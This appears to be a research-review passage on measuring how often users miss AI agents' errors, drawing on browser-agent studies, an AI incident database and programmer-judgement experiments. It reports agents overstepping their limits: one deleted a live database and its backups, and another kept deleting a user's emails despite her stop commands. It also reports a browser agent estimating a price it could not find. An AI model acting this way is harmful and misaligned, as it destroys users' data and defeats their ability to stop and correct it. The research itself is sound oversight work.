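Many everyday requests lack the fixed list of requirements that a programming task can have. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that operates a web browser and shows its steps in text and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

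In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at once: order a Hawaiian pizza, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could change the agent's plan or try again. Among the attempts that finished, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 for the pizza, 5 of 10 for the recipes and 10 of 12 for the aquarium.

These figures include attempts in which the agent made no error or the participant noticed the error, so they are not miss rates. In six aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this but still didn't get the right answer. Counting wrong final answers would give six misses, although only three participants failed to notice the estimate.

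In the recipe task, the number of failures depends on the standard used to judge the results. Only one of the ten results was fully correct. The researchers counted five as wrong and thought three others reasonable, though these left out some recipes. The remaining result apparently came from a participant who saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". An evaluator who required every recipe would count nine of the ten results as wrong.

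Participants also changed their minds as they worked. Some added dishes to their order after seeing the menu. Aquarium prices varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted the standard to each participant's changes and scored results from before and after a change separately. An evaluator who kept to the original request would count some results as missed failures even though the user had knowingly accepted them.

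The researchers also had to revise their scoring in the second study. Participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct, or could say there was not enough information to tell. The researchers had planned to mark every judgement as right or wrong, but during the study they realised that "insufficient information" was a reasonable response to several tasks. They decided which tasks these were before analysing the results.

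People in that study often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked sensible. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. But each display came with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to differences in task difficulty.

### An interface that did not reduce misses

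For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that listed requirements and assumptions and linked each one to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of which were wrong. They used the agent's ordinary display for four answers and the new interface for the other four.

The paper doesn't give the number of missed errors, but it follows from the percentages and average ratings.

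| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The miss rate was 46% with each display. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because participants accepted two correct answers that they would otherwise have rejected.

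The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect on accuracy was 0.18. The effect on the time people took when they found an error was −0.65, but its 95% interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new interface may not have made them faster.

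When people missed an error, the effect on their confidence was 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. The interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats the judgements as independent even though some came from the same people. If the effect is real, people became more confident that the agent's wrong answers were right, but did not accept more of them. The miss rate alone would not have shown this change.

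### Failures that users notice but cannot stop

Users can also notice an agent's error but be unable to do anything about it. Wang and colleagues examined 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures and sorted them into 12 types, such as unclear sources, too little control and actions beyond what the user had asked for. They grouped the types by whether the problem arose while the agent was working, after something had gone wrong, or over long use. An incident could belong to several types.

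In 152 incidents (22%), nobody noticed the failure before it affected later actions or other people. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 42, someone tried to stop the system or hand the work to a person, but the attempt failed. All three types count as missed failures by the usual definition.

One coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Another began deleting a Meta employee's emails while she watched, and kept going after she sent stop commands from her phone. It deleted more than 200 emails before she reached her computer and shut it down. Counting those deletions as missed failures would not measure how closely she was checking.

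The database records can't show how often users miss an agent's failures. Wang and colleagues found undetected failures in 25% of incidents where a person was involved at each step and 16% of those where the system took the lead. This difference doesn't mean that failures are easier to notice when an agent works alone, because a failure can enter a public database only after somebody discovers it. Wang and colleagues warn against using their counts to estimate how common any type is. They also note that the databases don't record how much the agent did after the last human input or whether anyone could have undone the result.

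### What to decide before counting

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by deciding before a study begins what counts as one failure, what a correct result is, what users can check, and when a user has accepted the result.

For tasks with many steps, it is simplest to count each original error once and record any later errors it causes under it. Researchers can then report separately how many finished tasks still contained an error. In the expenses example, they would report one original error, which the user caught, and no finished tasks with an error.

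The standard of correctness should specify which departures from the request are acceptable. Users can still change their minds, but they should record the change before accepting the result. Researchers can also ask them at that point to list any faults they know about. Researchers could then classify each error as corrected, knowingly accepted or missed. The participant with five recipes would have listed the missing sixth, so researchers would not have mistaken their decision for an oversight.

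Researchers also have to decide whether the standard covers the agent's conduct as well as its results. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, define failures by what users expect of an agent carrying out their work. Their definition includes taking an important action without approval, but excludes simply failing to solve a coding problem. It might therefore exclude the refund error, but it would include deleting files without permission, even if the agent's program was correct.

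Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents, who rated the most severe kinds of failure as the hardest to notice. The survey did not test what they noticed. If the users were right, a miss rate that weights every failure equally could make an agent's undetected errors look less harmful than they are.

Researchers should also report what tests, sources and time users had. In the third browser study, participants could search the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have made the results for the two displays more similar. They also doubt people would make that much effort in everyday use, so the same people might miss more errors at work.

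The number of missed failures can depend heavily on when a user is counted as having accepted a result. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, planted misleading lines in the code that a tool suggested to 55 students. For example, the tool might suggest counting down when the student needed to count up. Students failed the test if they inserted the line or typed it out without immediately changing it, even if they ran the program, saw the problem and corrected it a few minutes later. Students who failed more of these tests did only slightly worse on the finished program, and the correlation (−0.17) was weak enough that there may be no link.

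For work that is easy to correct, a better time to count a failure as missed is when the user hands the work to someone else or starts relying on it. For a payment or a deletion, it is the last moment when the user could have stopped the agent.

### Do these studies show complacency?

Nobody in the studies by Dissanayake and colleagues or Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did the same tasks without an agent. A person who wrote the timetable program by hand might also have merged back-to-back classes. Researchers could ask a second group to write the programs by hand to find out whether using an agent leads to worse programs. They could also show a third group the agent's code and say that a colleague wrote it, to find out whether people check less because an agent did the work.

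Programmers miss many errors even when checking is their only job. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were similarly confident about both. If each judgement was a choice between correct and incorrect, their d′ was about 0.6, not much better than guessing. They had no other work to attend to, so many of their errors probably occurred because the task was hard, as with the accounting errors in the emissions trial.

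The study by Dissanayake and colleagues provides some evidence that participants checked too little. If a good programmer should test each requirement in the task description, participants fell short in at least 29 of the 43 misses, because they made only general checks or none beyond those required. But the researchers had not told them to test every requirement. Some may also have read the code carefully, which the activity logs could not show.

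Whether more testing would have been worthwhile depends on how often the code was wrong and how much harm an error would do. Half of the programs that initially passed the checks had a silent defect. If a thorough test took five minutes and revealed four in five defects, it would be worth running if missing a defect were worse than losing 12.5 minutes. If only one in 50 such programs were defective, missing a defect would have to be worse than losing about five hours. Participants didn't know how many defects the researchers had planted, and one said that the tasks felt too low-stakes to deserve more effort.

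Professional developers have more to lose from a defect, but they take similar shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is a qualitative study of how developers oversee coding agents in their work, and it gives no miss rate. Mitchell and colleagues cite its finding that experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests, and treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. Trusting the tests may be sensible if they cover everything the program has to do, but the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that theirs did not.
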